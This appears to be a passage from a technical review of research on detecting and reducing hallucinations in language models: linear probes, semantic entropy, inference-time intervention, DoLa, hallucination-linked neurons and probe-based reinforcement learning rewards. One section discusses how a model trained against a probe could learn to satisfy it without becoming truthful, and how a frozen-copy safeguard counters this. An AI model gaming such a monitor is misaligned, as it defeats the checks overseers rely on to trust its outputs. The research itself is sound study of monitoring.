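Here $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If four of ten answers place Johnston's birth in Portland, three in Denver and three in Boston, the entropy is 1.09. If all ten name Portland in different words, it is 0. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) puts the computation for the extra samples at five to ten times that of generating one answer. A probe needs only one forward pass, and some probes are trained to predict the semantic entropy.

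*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with two sampling methods on four datasets. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while neither sampling method exceeded 0.541. But the datasets supplied both the right and the wrong answers. The probes used the model's representation of a supplied answer, while the sampling methods compared new answers that the model generated from the question alone. A question therefore got the same sampling score whichever supplied answer was being judged. Aiersilan attributes the near-chance scores to this mismatch, so the comparison doesn't show that probes are better.

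The supplied answers may also differ in ways unrelated to truth. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.986 on two benchmarks. In one benchmark, the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, so a probe could score well by recognising which answers a language model wrote.

### One direction, with restrictions

Lee and colleagues used supplied answers to study the form of the signal. For three models on three datasets, they calculated the difference in means between factual and hallucinated examples, which they call the mean shift. Scoring examples by this one direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression on all dimensions reached 0.928, or 0.952 when a penalty kept its weights small. The single direction gave about three quarters of the best probe's improvement over guessing.

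A simple classifier seems to be enough for the rest. A probe can outperform the difference in means by subtracting variation unrelated to the classes, as in the earlier example with sentiment and formality. A linear method that makes this correction reached an AUROC of 0.920. Small neural networks changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 compared with penalised logistic regression. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with non-linear probes, but for individual tokens in freely generated text.

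Lee and colleagues also found that removing the mean shift lowered detection to chance, 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would happen to any logistic regression. Suppose there are $n_0$ factual and $n_1$ hallucinated examples, $n$ in total, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. If all the probe's weights are 0, it gives every example the probability $n_1/n$, and the gradient of the loss is

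$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,h_i = \frac{n_0n_1}{n}\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

Removing the mean shift makes the two means equal, so the gradient of the loss is 0 for a probe that gives every example the same score. The loss has no lower minimum, so no probe does better. The result of 0.834 for the direction alone is therefore better evidence than the removal result that this direction carries most of the signal.

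Even this signal did not carry over to answers the model wrote itself. In a small test with 817 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, which is about chance level. This direction was almost at a right angle to the mean shift between the model's own right and wrong answers. The test doesn't rule out a useful direction for generated answers, but it would have to be learned from such answers.

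Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on models' own answers to trivia, maths and medical questions. Linear probes on three sizes of Qwen3 had AUROCs between 0.514 and 0.821, much lower than the scores on supplied answers. The models and questions also differ, so the use of supplied answers may not explain the whole gap. Adding a few trained vectors to the model's input raised the AUROC in most cases, for example from 0.755 to 0.868 for the largest model on trivia. With these vectors, a probe applied before the model answered beat the ordinary probe applied afterwards in eight of nine cases.

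### Does the signal transfer?

A probe that detects false answers to one kind of question may not detect them in another. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe for Gemma 3 12B on two of their datasets and tested it on the third, the AUROC was between 0.512 and 0.568, where 0.5 is chance. The added vectors raised it to 0.625 on trivia, but didn't help much on the medical questions and lowered it on maths.

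Lee and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the mean shifts for their three datasets was only about 0.12. They suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, though the directions may also partly reflect differences between the datasets. They cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues that such detectors don't transfer without retraining. They also mention a 2026 detector called DRIFT that reportedly generalises across datasets on freely generated answers, so the failure may not apply to every design.

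### Recall or truth?

Probes might fail to transfer because they detect something that only tends to accompany truth. Cheang and colleagues propose that probes detect whether the model drew on stored information about the subject. The model uses little such information when it invents a birthplace for Johnston, but when it wrongly gives "Chicago" for Obama, it draws on a strong association, much as it would for a correct answer.

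To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called an error associated if the distribution changed more than it did on average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well detectors separated each kind of error from right answers in Llama.

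| What the detector used | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All the detectors did well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones. Page views alone reached 0.87 on unassociated errors without any access to the model, so much of the probes' success on these errors may come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular third or so of subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular. Users may be less likely to check answers about popular subjects.

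Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for depending on the subject as much as right answers do, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the groups. An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly better than guessing, so the vectors contain some information beyond recall. A strong association doesn't prove that the model had the right answer available. The associated errors may include some made when the right answer was available and others made when the model had only the false association.

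Models sometimes answer wrongly despite having the correct knowledge. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J repeated a falsehood from its prompt, but a linear map could often still recover the true answer from its activations. Alvi and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues showing that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Semantic entropy does not catch these confident errors, because a model that always answers "Chicago" has an entropy of 0 even when that answer is wrong. Cheang and colleagues likewise found that consistency-based methods struggled with associated errors.

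### Departing from a source

When a model is given a source text, a detector can measure how much the answer depends on it. If the answer depends little on the source and heavily on the model's weights, this suggests that the model added something. Two such methods, ReDeEP and LUMINA, had AUROCs of 0.824 and 0.857 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied material. Rathmayr and colleagues list these results alongside 0.809 for a probe that predicts semantic entropy. The evaluations used text generated by different models, so the ranking is only approximate.

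Aiersilan tried a simpler measure, how widely the last answer token's attention is spread. On questions with a supporting passage, this spread in the first layer distinguished right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.866 and 0.941. It worked much less well on datasets without a passage. First-layer vectors still mostly represent single tokens, so the measure may largely detect whether the answer repeats words from the passage. If so, it could miss a false claim that uses the passage's words.

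A probe can detect hallucinations using the activations of a model other than the one that wrote the answer, so it works even when the writing model's activations are secret. Rathmayr and colleagues gave the source, the question and the finished answer to a second model, the observer, and trained a probe on its middle-layer vectors, averaged over the answer's tokens. After training on 15,090 labelled responses, the probe had an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observers. Leaving a generating model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. When the researchers asked the observers directly whether anything in the answer was unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, so the activations contained usable information that the observers' replies did not reflect.

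The observer compares two texts, and its activations can't reveal anything private about how the other model wrote the answer. Something similar may happen with trivia questions. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest model was usually the best detector for another model's answers, although each detector tended to do best on answers from its own model. A probe on the generating model may therefore succeed partly by using information that another model could get by reading the answer, which doesn't require the generating model to have registered its own error while writing.

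### When hallucinations are rare

AUROC compares one hallucinated answer with one sound answer, so it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. The share of warnings that are correct does. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, its scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and we set the threshold so that it catches 80% of hallucinations. It then also flags about 17% of sound answers. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

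| Hallucinated | Caught | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 280 | 108 | 72% |
| 100 | 80 | 149 | 35% |
| 10 | 8 | 164 | 5% |

In the last row, only 11% of warnings would be correct even with an AUROC of 0.952. The effect also appears in real data. In the test set used by Rathmayr and colleagues, 34.9% of responses were hallucinated, and their best probe had an F1 score of 0.763 at its default threshold. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two generating models that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses.

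Checking each entity separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of supported entities and its errors are independent, a biography with 20 correct names and dates has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

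## Can acting on internal states reduce hallucinations?

Flagging a doubtful answer with a probe does not improve the answer. To make a model state fewer falsehoods, researchers can change its activations or token probabilities while it generates text, use a warning to trigger a correction, or train the model on rewards from a probe. Any of these might reduce false statements only by making the model refuse more often, so we need to measure refusals as well as errors.

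### Shifting attention heads

Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers a model by adding a vector to the outputs of some attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. They ran LLaMA-7B on the questions paired with true and false answers from the dataset, and trained a probe on each head's output at the last token to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, but many were no better than guessing.

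They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they used the difference in means between true and false answers as a direction $\theta$, and measured the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's activations along it. At every step of generation, the head's output becomes

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_V + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta\Big)W_O$$

The best setting was $\alpha = 15$, a shift of 15 standard deviations, far outside the head's usual range. The added vector is the same for every token, so we can store it in the model's bias terms and apply it with almost no extra computation.

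TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. The main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In the table, Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The last column measures how badly each model predicts ordinary text.

| Model and method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Loss on ordinary text |
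|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| with fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 |
| with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 |
| with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported |
| with examples and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 |

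ITI doubled Alpaca's score, but on LLaMA-7B it worked less well than putting example answers in the prompt. The side effects were largest for Vicuna, whose share of informative answers fell from 93% to 84% (the first column divided by the second). The rise in its loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token in ordinary text fell by about half. With larger values of $\alpha$, LLaMA-7B increasingly answered "I have no comment".

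The same shift also raised accuracy on other datasets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, however, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4. Those two gains are weak evidence about answers the model writes itself, especially since Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from supplied answers failed on generated ones.

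### Contrasting two layers

DoLa changes the token probabilities and leaves the activations alone. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used the logit lens to compare layers of LLaMA-7B. When the next token was a name or date that the model had to recall, the readout kept changing until the last few layers. For words like "was", and for words copied from the question, it settled by the middle of the model. DoLa therefore favours tokens that gain probability late. If $q_N$ is the final distribution and $q_M$ the readout from an earlier layer, each token gets the score

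$$s(w) = \log\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}$$

and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State and considers only "Seattle" and "Olympia". The early layer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the last layer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary decoding would favour "Seattle", which is wrong. DoLa divides each last-layer probability by the early-layer one, which gives 0.67 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia". Rescaled to sum to 1, these ratios give "Olympia" a probability of 86%.

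The same calculation can make an error worse. If the early layer had given "Seattle" 30% and "Olympia" 70%, the ratios would be 2 and 0.57, and DoLa would raise "Seattle" from 60% to 78%. The method helps only if true answers tend to gain more probability in the late layers than false ones. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct misinformation the model learned in training.

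Ratios are also unreliable for very unlikely tokens. A nonsense word whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, which would easily give it the highest score. DoLa therefore excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

For each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose readout differs most from the final layer's, within a range that researchers choose using validation data. Higher ranges worked best for the short answers in TruthfulQA, and lower ranges worked best for long passages and reasoning. Choosing layers at random gave worse results than not using DoLa.

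DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 12 to 17 points on four sizes of LLaMA. The table shows how refusals changed in the two largest. Contrastive decoding is a related method that subtracts the log-probabilities of a smaller model, here LLaMA-7B, instead of those from an early layer. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming every refusal counted as truthful.

| Model and method | Truthful, with refusals | Refused | Truthful among answers given |
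|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% | 38.1% | 39% |
| with contrastive decoding | 81.5% | 62.7% | 50% |
| with DoLa | 56.4% | 8.2% | 53% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% | 19.1% | 38% |
| with contrastive decoding | 75.0% | 44.6% | 55% |
| with DoLa | 54.3% | 4.8% | 52% |

With DoLa, LLaMA-33B made false statements on 43.6% of questions, up from 37.5%, because it answered many questions it had previously refused. But a larger share of its answers was true. Contrastive decoding cut false statements to 18.5% of questions, mostly because the model refused more often. Which method is better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

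DoLa slowed generation by only 1% to 8%. It improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and helped models of every size except the smallest with maths problems. It also made models more likely to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. Contrasting layers in a small GPT-2 model didn't improve factuality.

### Newer models and supplied texts

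These gains may be smaller on current models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers first tested such methods on models with a starting accuracy of 2% to 33%, while modern instruction-tuned models score 55% to 83% on TruthfulQA. It finds that token-level methods add little on these modern models, possibly because alignment training had already achieved many of the same gains. It also identifies five evaluation choices that can each change the size of a reported improvement or turn it into a loss. Vicuna is a partial exception, since it started at 51.5% and still gained 22 points from ITI.

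Making a model rely more on what it has memorised can also conflict with using text in the prompt. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) examines several methods, including contrastive decoding, DoLa and ITI, and warns that improving factuality can make a model less faithful to its context. A method that helps with trivia might therefore be a poor choice for summarising reports, where the model should follow the report even if it contradicts what the model has memorised.

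### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons that predict hallucinations in six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. If neuron $u$ has activation $g_u$ and value $v_u$, they measured its contribution at each token as

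$$\frac{\|g_u v_u\|}{\|\mathrm{FFN}(x)\|}$$

They then trained a linear classifier on these contributions, with a penalty that set most weights to 0. The neurons with positive weights, at most 0.035% of the total, are the H-neurons.

On new trivia questions, classifiers that used only these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also did well on questions about invented things in five of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they were 43.1% accurate on these questions, which is below chance. Other neurons may also carry the signal, because a penalty of this kind tends to keep only one of several neurons that carry the same information.

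Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, give up a right answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect, although the effect was irregular in some models. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that a model may invent an answer because the user seems to expect one.

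None of these four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show that suppressing the neurons would reduce such errors. Less compliance can also be a disadvantage, because a user who supplies a recent fact wants the model to accept it, whereas the test with misleading texts counts following the prompt as a failure. The researchers consider simple suppression insufficient because it has to be balanced against helpfulness.

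### Acting only after a warning

A system can also let the model write normally and intervene only when a detector flags an answer. The simplest intervention is to withhold that answer. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 80 of the 100 hallucinations and 149 of the 900 sound answers. Withholding all 229 would lower the error rate among the answers users see from 10% to 2.6%, but users would lose about one in six of the sound answers.

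If each warning instead triggers a search for a source, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary search. The system would run 229 searches rather than 1,000 and could keep the 149 sound answers. This works only if the search finds a reliable source and the model follows it. The 20 hallucinations that the detector missed would remain in either case.

A third option is to have the model reconsider the flagged claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this at the interpretability company Goodfire with Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is hallucinated. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the system separately prompts the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The resulting sentence usually begins with something like "actually, let me check that". The system inserts it after the claim,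 and the model continues from there.

This reduced hallucinations by 31% without any further training. Most of the reduction came from the text after the insertions, because the model made fewer false claims once its answer contained visible corrections. The model properly corrected or retracted only about 21% of the hallucinations among the flagged claims.

### Training with a probe as the reward

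To improve this, Prasad and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. Two more probes estimated whether a correction or retraction had resolved the error, and their estimates served as the reward. The reward also required the text to be readable and specific. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, had labeled the training data for all four probes.

The table shows the results on long answers. Properly corrected or retracted claims count as removed in the reduction, which also includes a penalty for true claims that the model wrongly withdrew. "Best of 32" means the model wrote 32 responses to each warning and the probes helped select one.

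| Setup | Hallucinated claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, corrections inserted | 13.0 | 31% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, corrections inserted | not reported | 39% |
| Trained with probes, no corrections | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained with probes, corrections inserted, best of 32 | 9.6 | 58% |

The 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the model used together with its probes, while training alone reduced them by 10%. In the full system, the probes detected 56% of hallucinations, and the model corrected 22% of these, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

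The model didn't achieve this by making far fewer claims. Its answers averaged 63.6 claims before training, 63.4 after training without corrections, and 59.1 after training with corrections inserted. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In about 3% of answers, though, the insertions derailed the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote halfway through its answer that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

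Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data did worse, although the researchers evaluated only one training run. Asking Gemma to rate its own corrections also worked less well than using the probes. With 256 responses to choose from, the probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more.

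Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response. The comparison excludes the cost of labelling about five million claims to train the probes. Gemini also graded the final results, so the evaluation may share errors with the training labels, although the researchers checked over 500 examples by hand.

### Did the probes survive the training?

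A model trained against a probe might learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

The probes still worked after training. Using them to select the best of 32 responses resolved about 55% of the hallucinations they had flagged, whether they read the activations of the original model or the trained one. For the probes that trigger the warnings, 88% of warnings in the trained model were correct without inserted corrections, and the probes caught 61% of hallucinations, almost the same as before training.

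This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the harder case in which the reward comes from the activations of the model being trained. The researchers also say that more training might eventually defeat their safeguard. Training also made the model worse at defending true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. It stood by 29% to 44% of them before training and almost none afterwards. The reward probes gave credit for corrections and retractions, but not for defending a true claim. The problem affected about one claim per answer.

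### From benchmarks to ordinary use

The experiments with ITI, DoLa, H-neurons and Goodfire's probes all used open models and mostly benchmark questions. Li and colleagues have published a Llama 2 model with the ITI shift built into its weights, but this doesn't show how well the method works in a product.

Goodfire's system could work less well in ordinary use, where hallucinations may be rarer. Its test prompts asked for answers full of specific facts, and about 28% of the original model's claims were hallucinated. If only 2% were hallucinated, and the probes still caught 56% of hallucinations and flagged about 2% of the other claims, fewer than 40% of warnings would be correct. The trained model would then withdraw or "correct" almost every true claim the probes flagged.

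These studies mainly compare their methods with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of decoding, so they don't show how much the methods would add to a model that already looks facts up. ITI and DoLa can at best bring out knowledge the model already has. If the model never learned where someone was born, it should search or decline to answer, and a probe can help only by indicating when to do so.
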